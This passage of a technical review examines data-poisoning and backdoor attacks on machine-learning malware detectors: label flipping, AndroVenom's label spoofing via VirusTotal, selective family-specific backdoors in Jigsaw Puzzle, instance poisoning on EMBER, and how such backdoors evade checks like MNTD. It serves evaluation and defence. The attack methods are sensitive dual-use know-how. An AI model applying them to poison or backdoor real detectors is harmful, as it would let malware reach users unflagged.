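| Logistic regression | 92.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| Support vector machine | 92.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% |
| Random forest | 83.7% | 80.1% | 72.8% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 71.9% | 83.3% | 76.9% |

The perceptron, a small neural network, improved by 11 points after poisoning, and the support vector machine did better with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%. Each result comes from a single run, so these changes may be mostly due to chance.

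There also seems to be a problem with the test labels. Aryal and colleagues write that they poisoned only the training data. But the share of test files labelled benign can be calculated from accuracy, precision and recall, and in their results it rises from 35% without poisoning to 38% at 10% poisoning and 41% at 20%. Only one of the 24 results, logistic regression at 20%, doesn't fit this pattern. Flipping 10% and 20% of the test labels would produce almost exactly this rise.

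If the test labels were flipped too, much of the apparent damage isn't real. With 10% of those labels wrong, a logistic regression's measured accuracy would fall from 92.3% to 83.9% even if none of its predictions changed, and the reported figure is 83.3%. In that case, the study can't show how much label flipping harms a detector, because that would require test files with their original labels.

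### AndroVenom: benign apps labelled as malware

Lan and colleagues tested the opposite kind of false label, where harmless apps are labeled as malware, and held the false-positive rate constant. Their method, AndroVenom, adds a known malicious file to harmless Android apps so that antivirus engines flag them, which they call label spoofing. They uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, and all were flagged, by 13 of 62 engines on average. That is enough to count as malware under a rule that requires five detections. They also uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding the file, and no engine flagged any of them, so the added file caused the false labels.

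The training experiments used simulated false labels and involved no further uploads. The dataset contained 20,329 malicious apps from 196 families and 20,769 benign apps from 50 Google Play categories, all from 2022 and 2023. Each of ten random splits used 80% of the apps for training and 20% for testing.

They tested five detectors. A linear model, boosted trees and a five-layer neural network all used Drebin's features. The other two were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. One used MaMaDroid features, which describe the order in which an app calls Android functions. The other used MalScan features, which describe how central each function is in the app's network of calls.

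The indiscriminate attack labels randomly chosen benign training apps as malware. The paper describes the poisoning rates as shares of the benign apps, but the counts match shares of the whole training set. A 1% rate means 328 of about 32,900 apps, and a 20% rate means 6,575 apps, or about 40% of the benign ones.

The table shows the share of malware that each detector caught, averaged over the ten splits.

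| Detector | 0.1% FPR, no poison | 0.1% FPR, 5% poison | 0.1% FPR, 20% poison | 1% FPR, no poison | 1% FPR, 5% poison | 1% FPR, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 60.1% | 48.1% | 23.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 57.3% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2% | 78.1% | 71.8% | 96.5% | 95.1% | 91.3% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 14.7% | 7.9% | 90.3% | 77.7% | 46.7% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 53.0% | 40.8% | 85.8% | 84.7% | 80.5% |
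| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 67.0% | 56.2% | 88.4% | 87.6% | 81.6% |

(FPR is the false-positive rate.)

The measured loss of detection depends heavily on the chosen false-positive rate. With 5% poison, the neural network's detection rate fell by 40 percentage points at a 0.1% false-positive rate but by only about 13 at 1%. The boosted trees lost 7 points at 0.1% and 1.4 at 1%, so a tester who looked only at the 1% figures might have concluded that the poison had not affected the trees.

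1% poison did much less damage to most detectors. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the detection rate fell by 11.6 points for the neural network, 3.6 for the MaMaDroid forest, 3.2 for the linear model, 1.8 for the MalScan forest and 1.3 for the boosted trees. The paper's headline figure of a 15% loss from 1% poison is therefore roughly right only for the neural network.

Lan and colleagues also held the detection rate fixed and measured false alarms. At 95% detection, the linear model flagged 1.7% of benign apps without poison, 3.6% with 5% poison and 12.0% with 20% poison. The corresponding false alarm rates were 2.1%, 6.9% and 13.9% for the neural network and 0.6%, 1.0% and 3.0% for the boosted trees. At 90% detection, the rates for the two random forests rose from 1.9% without poison to 2.9% with 20% poison (MaMaDroid) and from 1.2% to 2.6% (MalScan).

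Lan and colleagues calculated a new threshold for every model, so these results show that the models became worse at ranking malware above benign apps. Random false labels wouldn't cause this in a model that learned the probabilities perfectly. It probably happened because the models memorised some of the mislabelled apps and gave high scores to other benign apps like them, as in the last row of the worked example. Of the three Drebin detectors, the boosted trees lost the least, which Lan and colleagues credit to each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The MalScan forest lost even less at 0.1% false positives with 5% and 20% poison.

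The paper doesn't give results at the clean model's threshold. An operator who kept that threshold would probably have seen more false alarms first, and perhaps no extra missed malware.

### How firm are the figures at 0.1%?

Each test set had about 4,150 benign apps, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about four false positives. The threshold therefore depends on a handful of unusual apps, and it varied a lot from split to split. Without poison, the neural network's detection rate had a standard deviation of 13.5 points at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 1.0 point at 1%. Lan and colleagues describe no validation set, so they presumably chose the thresholds using the test apps.

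A normal distribution also fits the clean linear model's extreme scores poorly. The model detected 92.4% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. If benign and malware scores were normally distributed with equal spread, it would have detected about 75% at a 0.1% rate, but it detected only 60.1%. Some benign apps evidently get very high scores even without poisoning.

A repeat of the attack on the three Drebin detectors used only 1,000 apps. Each test set had about 100 benign apps, so a 0.1% false positive rate allowed less than one false positive. The results reported at 0.1% are therefore results at zero false positives, and they depend on the single highest-scoring benign app. The neural network's detection rate fell from 66.8% to 46.4% with 1% poison, but the standard deviations were 25 and 28 points.

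Lan and colleagues compared each poisoning rate with the next one up using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be larger than those in another. They report a significant drop in most cases. That is surprising for the small test, because the average detection rate rose in four of the 30 steps and in another fell only from 54.6% to 54.3%, with standard deviations of about 22 points. The difference between no poison and 20% poison is much clearer, especially for the neural network, whose detection rate fell from 66.8% to 2.0%.

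The false-positive rate at fixed detection also rose almost in proportion to the poisoning rate, with correlations above 0.95 for all five detectors in the large test. Each correlation is calculated from only six averages, but the false-positive rates don't depend on the four highest-scoring apps and are probably the more reliable evidence.

### AndroVenom's attack on one chosen app

The targeted version is meant to make the detector flag one harmless app without changing how it classifies other apps. Lan and colleagues chose TikTok. They made slightly different copies of its feature list, labelled them all as malware and added them to the training data. Five copies are 0.015% of the training set. The success rate here is the share of the ten splits in which the detector flagged the unaltered TikTok app.

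| Detector | 1% FPR, 5 copies | 0.1% FPR, 5 copies | 0.1% FPR, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Without the poison, no detector flagged TikTok. Malware detection hardly changed at a 1% false positive rate, with the linear model catching 92.5% without poison and 92.1% with five poisoned copies. Five apps were enough to change the verdict on one chosen app, while the indiscriminate attack used 328 apps at its lowest rate and lowered detection slightly in nearly all cases.

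The choice of threshold alone can determine whether the attack succeeds. Against the linear model, the attack with five copies succeeded every time at a 1% false positive rate and never at 0.1%. Even 1,000 copies didn't help at 0.1%. The poison presumably raised TikTok's score to somewhere between the two thresholds. To be flagged at the 0.1% threshold, TikTok would have to score higher than all but about four of the benign test apps.

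A high threshold protects a benign app from this attack because the attacker has to push the app's score above it. The same threshold helps an attacker who backdoors malware, because the malware's score only has to stay below it. Both attack success rates are therefore incomplete without the threshold, and assuming the wrong one would bias them in opposite directions.

TikTok is also only one app, so the results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on apps that look less like other benign software, or more like malware.

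Yang and colleagues' attack on chosen files lowered F1 by at most 0.15 percentage points on average, but they report no results at a fixed false-positive rate. In the worked example, giving 0.3% of benign files malware-like scores also lowers F1 at the 0.5 cutoff by about 0.15 points, while the miss rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate rises from 2.8% to 67%. There is no evidence that this happened to any of their detectors, but a steady F1 score doesn't rule it out.

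### Disguised malware labelled as benign

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) studied false labels on malware altered to avoid detection. They used five existing programs to disguise Windows malware and collected 44,347 disguised files sorted by family and 33,596 sorted by type. They then added some of these files to the training data of a boosted-tree detector that used EMBER's features. The added files made up 0.1% to 20% of the training data, and the share of them falsely labeled "benign" ranged from none to all, which gave 99 trained detectors for each collection. They removed ordinary files to keep the classes balanced.

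With the family collection, a detector trained without disguised files missed 26.1% of the disguised malware in the test set. When mislabeled disguised files made up 0.5% of the training data, the detector missed 92.8%. F1 on ordinary test files was 0.996 in both cases.

Adding disguised files can't by itself explain the increase in missed malware, because the effect depended on how the files were labelled. When all the added files were labelled correctly, or only 10% of the labels were false, the detector generally missed less of the disguised malware than it had before the files were added. When 20% or more of the labels were false, it missed more at every poisoning rate.

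An F1 of 0.996 also limits the general damage. Even if all its errors were misses, the poisoned detector missed at most 0.8% of ordinary malware, about the same as the clean one. The effect that needs both the poison and the disguise is therefore about 67 points. This resembles a backdoor whose trigger is the traces left by the disguising programs, although nobody chose them for that purpose. The estimate is approximate because the ordinary and disguised test sets contain different files.

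The test also made the attack fairly easy. The same programs produced the disguised files for training and testing, and some of those files were duplicates. Košťál and Jureček discovered the duplicates only after the poisoning experiment, but expect them to have had little influence. The ordinary test files were also easy to classify, because the collection contains only 17 families with many similar members. On the collection sorted by type, the unpoisoned detector caught only 27.5% of the malware.

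The effect was smaller on that second collection. The unpoisoned detector already missed 72.9% of the disguised files, so false labels could raise the miss rate by at most 27.1 percentage points.

Košťál and Jureček don't state the cutoff for the retrained detectors, so it is unclear how many disguised files would get through at 0.1% false positives. The clean detector for the family collection had a precision of 0.9999. If the test set was balanced, that detector's false-positive rate was about 0.01%, and an operator could have lowered the threshold considerably. That might have caught some of the missed 92.8%, but the paper doesn't report the scores needed to check this.

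They do state a threshold for a separate task, deciding which disguised files evade the published EMBER detector. They reused Anderson and Roth's strict threshold of 0.871, but applied it to a later model trained on the 2018 data and, as they acknowledge, did not check that the false-positive rate was still below 0.1%. At this threshold, the later model caught only 42.1% of the family collection before any files were disguised. Some of those misses may have occurred because the threshold was too strict for the later model. Testing the model on benign files would show how far the threshold could be lowered while keeping the false-positive rate below 0.1%.

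## What can a steady overall accuracy hide?

Overall accuracy is an average over every file in a test set, so misclassifying a small group of files hardly changes it. Suppose a clean model catches all 100 members of one malware family in a 50,000-file test, and the poisoned model misses all of them. Accuracy falls by 100/50,000, or 0.2 percentage points. If the poisoned model also corrects 100 of the clean model's mistakes on other files, accuracy doesn't fall.

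### Class balance and F1

The table shows the effect of those 100 misses in two tests of 50,000 files. In both, the clean model misses 5% of all malware and flags 1% of benign files.

| Test set | Accuracy | F1 | Miss rate, all malware | Miss rate, this family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 malicious files | 97.0% → 96.8% | 96.9% → 96.7% | 5.0% → 5.4% | 0% → 100% |
| 5,000 malicious files | 98.6% → 98.4% | 93.1% → 92.1% | 5.0% → 7.0% | 0% → 100% |

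F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. It leaves out correctly classified benign files, so when malware is rare, errors change it more than they change accuracy. Suciu and colleagues used it for that reason in their 2018 experiments on Drebin's collection, where 5,560 of the 123,453 apps are malicious. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 95.5% accurate on that collection but have an F1 of zero.

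But F1 and the miss rate are still averages over families, and the largest families dominate them. In the Android dataset used in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, 13 of the 400 malware families account for more than three-quarters of the malicious apps. A detector could miss every app in the other 387 families and still catch most of the malware.

A tester needs each family's miss rate from both the suspect model and a clean one, because some families are hard to detect even without an attack. In *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware identified from expert reports, at least 42 antivirus engines flagged each Cookiethief sample, while some Gigabud samples were flagged by none. A high miss rate on Gigabud would suggest poisoning only if a clean model did better.

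### Checking families one at a time

Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) tested a check of this kind on EMBER in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*. They separately attacked each of the 234 families that had at least 100 files, using poisoned files meant to make the detector miss the whole family even when no trigger was present. The check runs 20 files from each family, 4,680 in all, through the detector before and after every retraining. It raises an alarm if the detection rate for any family drops by more than 20 percentage points.

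With 1% of the training data poisoned, the check caught 99.2% of the attacks on boosted trees and 98.8% of those on a neural network. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper's table gives 0.01% to 0.02% but its text gives 0.5% to 1%.

These attacks were not very stealthy. At a 1% poisoning rate, the boosted trees' average detection rate for the target family fell from 95% to 47%, and their accuracy on the whole test set fell from 98% to 95%. That three-point drop means about 6,000 more errors on the 200,000 test files. The targeted families average only about 1,000 files each in the whole dataset, so most of the new errors must have been on other software.

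Other attacks of this type seem more precise. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attack on a logistic regression detector. At a contamination rate of 15%, the attack raised the miss rate for the chosen malware above 80%, with little effect on other malware or benign software. Checking accuracy for each malware family would be far more useful here than checking overall accuracy.

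The check has one large gap, which is that it uses plain files, so a backdoor doesn't move the family's score.

### A backdoor for one family

Most malware backdoors are universal, meaning the trigger is supposed to hide any malware that carries it. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2023) describes a selective attack, because malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own. An automatic search looks for a trigger that makes the detector classify a sample as benign only when combined with features that the attacker's malware family already has.

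The experiment used 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, of which 14,775 were malicious. The researchers trained a neural network on two-thirds of the apps, using 10,000 of Drebin's features, and tested it on the rest. They put the trigger into 100 benign apps, a poisoning rate of 0.1% of the training set, and left the labels correct. They repeated this for ten target families, training five times for each, and reported four measures:

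- the attack success rate on the target family, which the attacker wants to be high;
- the attack success rate on all other malware carrying the same trigger, which the attacker wants to be low;
- the false-positive rate on benign apps with the trigger;
- F1 on clean files, with no trigger anywhere.

The first three measures include only files that the clean model classifies correctly without the trigger. The false-positive rate on triggered benign apps stayed below 0.1% for every family. The table gives the other three measures.

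| Target family | Apps in dataset | Target family missed | Other malware missed | F1 on clean files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 34 | 97.7% | 18.3% | 0.927 |
| Mobisec | 48 | 97.9% | 23.4% | 0.927 |
| Adwo | 60 | 81.0% | 28.2% | 0.928 |
| Youmi | 65 | 80.0% | 47.6% | 0.928 |
| Cussul | 117 | 91.6% | 66.3% | 0.927 |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95.4% | 50.0% | 0.927 |
| Anydown | 188 | 95.9% | 14.0% | 0.924 |
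| Leadbolt | 210 | 92.7% | 8.7% | 0.925 |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74.2% | 12.3% | 0.923 |
| Kuguo | 2,845 | 96.8% | 41.2% | 0.912 |

The clean model's F1 was 0.926. Mobisec's trigger is fairly selective, since it hides 98% of Mobisec and 23% of other malware. Cussul's trigger is less selective, since it also hides two-thirds of other malware. F1 is 0.927 for both and doesn't reflect this difference, because it is measured only on files without a trigger. The researchers also built a universal backdoor with 4% poison, using the method of Severi and colleagues. It hid 89% of all test malware, and F1 was 0.924.

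Overall F1 fell noticeably only when Kuguo was the target family. It was 0.912 in the paper's table, although the text puts F1 above 0.92 in every case. If the clean model's errors were evenly split between misses and false alarms, about 125 extra misses would explain the drop. The test set should contain roughly 940 Kuguo apps. If all the extra misses were Kuguo apps, the poisoned model would miss an additional 13% of that family even without the trigger, and checking accuracy by family would be worthwhile. If they were spread over the other 399 families, the check would show little change in any of them.

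*PBP* later rebuilt the Kuguo attack on the same data and reported its results as accuracy. Accuracy on clean files was between 98.5% and 98.6% at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%, while the backdoor hid 83% to 99.9% of triggered Kuguo malware. On this mix of files, an accuracy of 98.5% corresponds to about the same number of errors as an F1 of 0.926, although it looks much better. The main results table in *PBP* has no column for other malware with the trigger, so it doesn't show whether the rebuilt backdoor was selective.

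### Specific to the trigger, or to the attacker's malware?

A backdoor can depend entirely on its trigger and still not be selective. A universal backdoor, for example, can have a trigger-specific effect of close to 100 points. Measuring selectivity means comparing two groups of malware that both carry the trigger.

The simplest measure is the gap between the two success rates, which is 74.5 points for Mobisec, 25.3 for Cussul and 84.0 for Leadbolt. An overall success rate for all malware would give almost the opposite impression. Leadbolt's trigger would score only about 10%, because the family makes up about 70 of the nearly 4,900 malicious apps in the test set, and a reader would probably conclude that the attack had failed. Cussul's trigger would score about 67% and look much more dangerous, although it protects its family's author slightly less well than Leadbolt's does.

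Rates also make selective triggers look narrower than they are. In the test set, Mobisec's trigger can hide about 16 Mobisec apps and more than 1,000 other malicious apps. Other authors' malware would carry the trigger only if they learned about it or it occurred by accident, so most of this potential harm may never happen. But an operator who wants to know how much malware could get through should look at the number of apps the trigger can hide.

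The gap also includes whatever the trigger does without poisoning, and none of the paper's tables gives the clean-model floor. A fuller measure calculates the trigger-specific effect separately for each group and subtracts:

selectivity = effect on the target family − effect on other malware

Suppose a clean model already misses 60% of other malware carrying Cussul's trigger, but only 10% of Cussul. Poisoning would then add about 82 percentage points to the miss rate for Cussul and 6 for the rest, ignoring the few plain files that the poisoned model misses. The poison would be highly selective, and the leak would come from the trigger's resemblance to ordinary software. But the published figures would also fit a clean model that missed almost none of either group, in which case the poison would have caused nearly all of the leak.

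### Why some triggers leak

The researchers think Cussul and Tencentprotect leak because their common features are also common in other malware, perhaps through shared code. To check, they fitted a simple statistical model to separate each of four families from the remaining malware. The error was 0.0313 for Cussul and 0.0088 for Tencentprotect, against 0.0010 for Leadbolt and 0.0006 for Mobisec. The two leaky families were harder to separate. However, four families is a small sample, and Mobisec leaks more than Leadbolt despite its lower error.

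Another of their measurements, the average distance between apps, suggests the opposite. Cussul's apps are on average 3.99 from each other and 6.90 from other families' malware, which makes Cussul the most distinct of the ten families in relative terms. Leadbolt's trigger leaks least, yet its apps are 6.71 from each other and 8.28 from other families' malware. Average distance may be too crude a measure, since a family can be compact and still have a few near neighbours in many other families.

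Results on the 13 largest families were more mixed. Dowgin's trigger hid 97.7% of Dowgin and 85.4% of other malware. Artemis's trigger hid 58.5% of Artemis and 58.2% of other malware, so it was hardly selective at all. Artemis looks like an antivirus product's generic label rather than a real family, so its members may have little in common for a trigger to complement. Across all 13 families, the share of other malware hidden ranged from 12% to 85%, while F1 stayed between 0.912 and 0.932.

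The experiments so far changed feature lists. To put a trigger into a working app, the researchers inserted pieces of code from benign apps, and each piece brought extra features with it. The table shows how this affected seven of the ten families.

| Target family | Feature lists: target missed | Feature lists: others missed | Real code: target missed | Real code: others missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
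| Mobisec | 97.9% | 23.4% | 92.5% | 13.3% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% | 79.1% | 4.1% |
| Cussul | 91.6% | 66.3% | 88.9% | 62.8% |
| Adwo | 81.0% | 28.2% | 97.0% | 90.8% |
| Youmi | 80.0% | 47.6% | 92.6% | 87.5% |
| Airpush | 74.2% | 12.3% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Kuguo | 96.8% | 41.2% | 99.8% | 91.9% |

The attacks on the last four families lost nearly all their selectivity, and their triggers grew a lot, from 34 features to 147 for Adwo and from 27 to 73 for Kuguo. Reporting only the success rate on the target family would make these four attacks appear to get stronger. They may have turned into universal backdoors, or the borrowed code may make any app look harmless to any detector, poisoned or not. The missing clean-model test matters most here because it could distinguish between these explanations. When the researchers penalised extra features during the search, Adwo's leak fell to 59%, while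 87% of Adwo remained hidden.

### Does a leak matter if nobody notices it?

*Jigsaw Puzzle* argues that a success rate of 50% to 60% on other malware doesn't mean the attack has failed, because the backdoor still escapes detection. The evidence comes from MNTD, a method for detecting backdoors in trained models. MNTD trains thousands of practice models, half of them with random backdoors, then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs on a set of test inputs.

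MNTD's detection results are measured by area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. At its best setting, MNTD scored 0.960 on a universal backdoor but between 0.518 and 0.545 on selective backdoors for Mobisec, Leadbolt and Tencentprotect. The researchers say MNTD also failed to detect Cussul's backdoor, despite the 66% leak.

This argument is about stealth, which depends on whichever test the defender runs. It is reasonable from the attacker's side, because Cussul's author loses nothing if the trigger would also hide a rival's malware, as long as no one finds out. But the backdoor's specificity depends on which files the poisoned model gets wrong, whether or not anyone checks them.

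In the paper's hardest test, the attacker had 30% of the training data, designed the trigger on a different type of model and used real code. The trigger for Mobisec hid 81% of other malware and the one for Tencentprotect hid 85%, so these backdoors were close to universal. MNTD still failed to catch them. Selectivity can't explain that failure, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between MNTD's practice models and the models under attack.

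MNTD's failure on Tencentprotect was also strange. Its score was 0.002, far worse than guessing, which means it rated nearly every clean model as more suspicious than nearly every backdoored one. A defender couldn't reverse the verdicts without knowing beforehand that they were backwards. But the two groups evidently differed in some measurable way, so a better detector might have caught the backdoors.

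The amount of poison may also explain some of the selective backdoors' stealth. In the comparison that used realisable triggers, MNTD scored 0.862 on the universal backdoor and at most 0.524 on the selective ones, but the universal backdoor used 40 times as much poison. At the selective backdoors' 0.1% poisoning rate, the universal backdoor hid only 34% of malware, and the paper doesn't report MNTD's score against that weaker version. A fair test of whether selectivity makes a backdoor harder to find would use the same amount of poison for both kinds.

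A leak helps a defender who already suspects a particular trigger. Adding Cussul's trigger to almost any collection of malware would expose the backdoor, because the classifier would miss most of the collection. The same test with Leadbolt's trigger would show a miss rate of around 10% unless the collection contained a lot of Leadbolt. The tester therefore has to add the trigger to each family separately and compare both models' miss rates for each one.

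### Attacks on a single file

The smallest possible target is one file, as in AndroVenom's attack on TikTok. One extra error in a 50,000-file test changes accuracy by only 0.002 percentage points, so any visible change comes from the attack's unintended effects on other files.

Shapira and colleagues designed their main attack to hide one malicious file while the detector kept catching the rest of its family. They added three extra sections to the benign programs most similar to the chosen file, retrained the detector on them, and added the same sections to the file itself. They ran 23,400 such attacks, on 100 files from each of the 234 families. The figures below are averages.

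| Detector | Target files still detected | Poison needed | Accuracy on clean test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 50% | 4.1% | 97.85% |
| Boosted trees | 0% | 8.7% | 97.12% |
| Neural network | 50% | 3.7% | 95.42% |
| Neural network | 0% | 7.5% | 94.91% |

Without poison, the accuracies were 97.87% and 95.72%. The boosted trees lost 0.75 points, which on EMBER's 200,000 test files means 1,500 additional errors to hide one file, although Shapira and colleagues describe accuracy as barely affected. At the 50% level the same detector lost only 0.02 points, or about 40 files, so nearly all the loss came from the extra poison needed to make the attack reliable.

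The family check did not work against these attacks. With the alarm set at a 20-point drop, it caught at most 0.13% of them. With the alarm at 5 points, it caught 73% on boosted trees but raised false alarms 70% of the time. Each file in a sample of 20 accounts for five points, so one or two changed verdicts are enough to trigger the 5-point alarm, and retraining changes a few verdicts anyway.

The attack may also be less narrow than its name, "instance poisoning", suggests. Shapira and colleagues confirmed that the detector still caught other members of the family, but those files didn't have the three extra sections. The test shows that the misses depend on the trigger. To show that the misses also depend on the chosen file, the researchers would have to add the same sections to its relatives and to unrelated malware. If the detector missed those too, this would be an ordinary universal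 backdoor. Choosing benign programs that resemble the target may well narrow the effect, but the attack also worked, less efficiently, with benign programs picked at random.

The attack by Suciu and colleagues is easier to interpret because it has no trigger. In its Android version, the attacker wants the detector to miss one particular malicious app. To do this, the attacker adds benign apps to the training data, each with about ten of the target's features and its correct label. The researchers tried 1,717 targets, using up to 425 poisoned apps for each. Half the attacks succeeded, using 77 poisoned apps on average, and the performance drop ratio was 0.99.

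Even at that ratio, the poisoned detector may have missed dozens more malicious apps. The clean detector's F1 was 0.94, so a ratio of 0.99 means a fall of about 0.009. The test set held some 2,200 malicious apps. If the clean detector made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and all the new errors were misses, about 40 more malicious apps got through in order to hide one. This estimate is rough because the published ratio is rounded and F1 varies a little with any retraining.

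In their experiment on images, the attack succeeded on 70 of 100 pictures with a ratio of 0.97. When the researchers looked into the drop, they found that the network was also misclassifying other pictures similar to the target. They concluded that, for neural networks, attacking one picture is hard to separate from attacking a whole class.

An attacker can't always predict the collateral damage either. In one of the Android tests, the attacker had only 851 training apps and could change only some of the features. The ratio was 0.67 on the attacker's own model, which would suggest a very conspicuous attack, but 0.99 on the real detector. A ratio measured on a stand-in model is therefore a poor guide to the ratio on the detector in use.

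A tester who suspects an attack on a single file can look for collateral damage among the files most similar to the target, where it is most likely. If the target is malicious, the tester can take perhaps the 100 nearest malicious test files and count how many the clean model catches but the poisoned model misses. If the 40 or so extra misses in the Android experiment were all close neighbours of the target, this count would be very high, while the performance drop ratio would still be 0.99.

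The same question applies to the much more efficient attack by Yang and colleagues in 2026. They attacked 60 files at once from their test set of about 48,000. With labels from 13 antivirus engines, the attack succeeded on about 46 of the 60, averaged over detectors and amounts of poison. Those 46 errors alone would lower accuracy by about 0.1 points. The average F1 fell by only 0.06, so this figure shows no sign of damage beyond the targets.

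But that figure is an average over eight detectors. F1 fell by 0.42 points for both MalGraph, which analyses a program's structure as a graph, and InceptionV3, which treats the file as an image. It rose by 0.48 points for a detector that reads sequences of instructions, which offset much of the loss in the average. A fall of 0.42 points amounts to roughly 200 files, several times the number of targets. Some of it may be ordinary variation between training runs, and F1 doesn't show which files they were. One individual target in a related test was a copy of the WannaCry ransomware, and an operator would want to know whether the poisoned detectors still caught the other copies.

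## Could chance or changing software explain the result?

A detector's miss rate can change without any poisoning. Retraining changes some verdicts by chance, and new malware is often harder to detect than old malware. A tester needs to know how large these effects are before blaming poisoning for a rise in misses.

### Three sources of chance

An attack success rate depends partly on which files the tester happens to use, which benign files carry the poison, and random choices made during training. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) similarly separates test data, training data and training randomness, and adds a fourth source of variation, wrong labels in the test set.

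Chance variation from the choice of test files is the easiest to calculate. If a model misses a share p of n independent files, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The true margin is wider if errors are correlated, as they may well be when many test files belong to one malware family.

The tester can only detect the other two sources by training the model several times. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source at a time across five tasks, with 200 training runs for each. Resampling the data changed the results most, and random starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. Most of the data effect seemed to come from the limited size of the test sets, so this effect should be smaller in malware studies with 100,000 test files.

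A larger test set doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models, a 1,000-item test had a sampling error of ±3.4 points. Retraining on the same data with a different random seed produced variation about twice as large.

### The trigger-value study

The October 2026 study by Utomo and colleagues shows how much a backdoor's success can vary between runs. They trained LightGBM models, which are boosted trees rather than neural networks, on a fifth of the labelled training files from EMBER 2018 and from the 64-bit Windows part of EMBER2024. The trigger always used the same 17 features on the first dataset and the same 19 on the second. They compared eight ways of choosing values for these features, always at a 1% poisoning rate.

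Each condition was run three times. The tables give the mean attack success rate and its standard deviation, followed by the share of poisoned files removed by Isolation Forest, a filter that was set to treat 2% of the training data as unusual. "Malware-like" carriers are benign files chosen for their similarity to malware.

EMBER2024, 64-bit Windows files:

| Trigger values | Success, random carriers | Success, malware-like carriers | Poison removed, random | Poison removed, malware-like |
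|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 15.7% ± 2.0 | 99.1% ± 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Common, with little influence | 15.4% ± 0.3 | 99.0% ± 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Combined | 7.2% ± 0.6 | 72.3% ± 17.5 | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Benign-leaning, limited frequency | 15.5% ± 0.3 | 95.8% ± 0.0 | 83.6% | 78.9% |
| Benign-leaning | 17.4% ± 3.3 | 93.4% ± 0.2 | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Little influence, found together | 11.4% ± 0.8 | 98.9% ± 0.6 | 2.8% | 10.3% |
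| Typical of benign files | 2.7% ± 0.1 | 67.2% ± 19.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 95th percentile | 9.7% ± 1.8 | 92.7% ± 5.8 | 22.8% | 29.1% |

EMBER 2018:

| Trigger values | Success, random carriers | Success, malware-like carriers | Poison removed, random | Poison removed, malware-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 77.7% ± 14.5 | 97.9% ± 0.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Common, with little influence | 69.7% ± 6.3 | 98.9% ± 0.2 | 100% | 99.7% |
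| Combined | 46.9% ± 8.0 | 86.9% ± 1.1 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Benign-leaning, limited frequency | 60.7% ± 8.4 | 95.4% ± 2.5 | 89.0% | 90.3% |
| Benign-leaning | 74.8% ± 12.6 | 88.7% ± 0.1 | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Little influence, found together | 28.8% ± 10.8 | 79.3% ± 18.9 | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Typical of benign files | 5.8% ± 1.6 | 42.7% ± 17.9 | Under 0.1% | 0% |
| 95th percentile | 45.6% ± 8.8 | 93.7% ± 1.8 | 26.3% | 6.3% |

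On EMBER2024, the attack success rate ranged from 2.67% to 99.14%, while clean accuracy stayed between 98.52% and 98.85%. The stronger attacks, which used malware-like carriers, had slightly higher clean accuracy. It was at least 98.71% for every trigger, compared with at most 98.58% with random carriers. The reason is unclear, but a tester who expected the strongest backdoors to have the lowest clean accuracy would have picked the weaker attacks.

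As on EMBER 2018, general damage can't explain the high success rates, because models this accurate miss at most about 3% of plain malware.

The share of poison the filter removed doesn't closely match the backdoors' success rates either. The filter removed nearly all the poison with rare values, which produced one of the strongest backdoors, and none of the poison with typical benign values, which produced the weakest. But the trigger made of low-influence values that occur together had a 98.9% success rate on EMBER2024, and the filter removed only 10% of its poison. Two other filters gave broadly similar results.

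### One interval, worked through

With malware-like carriers on EMBER2024, the Combined trigger had a success rate of 72.34% and a standard deviation of 17.51 points. Utomo and colleagues report 120,000 malicious test files, so the margin of error from sampling those files is

1.96 × √(0.7234 × 0.2766 / 120,000) = 0.0025, or ±0.25 points.

The standard deviation between runs is 17.51 points, so the standard error for three runs is 17.51/√3, or 10.1 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so a 95% interval uses a multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96, which gives a margin of about ±43 points.

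That interval goes from 29% to well over 100%, although a success rate can't exceed 100%. The formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution, so it gives only a rough range for three values with that limit. Still, success rates of about 82%, 82% and 52% would produce the published mean and deviation, and the difference between 82% and 52% would matter to an attacker.

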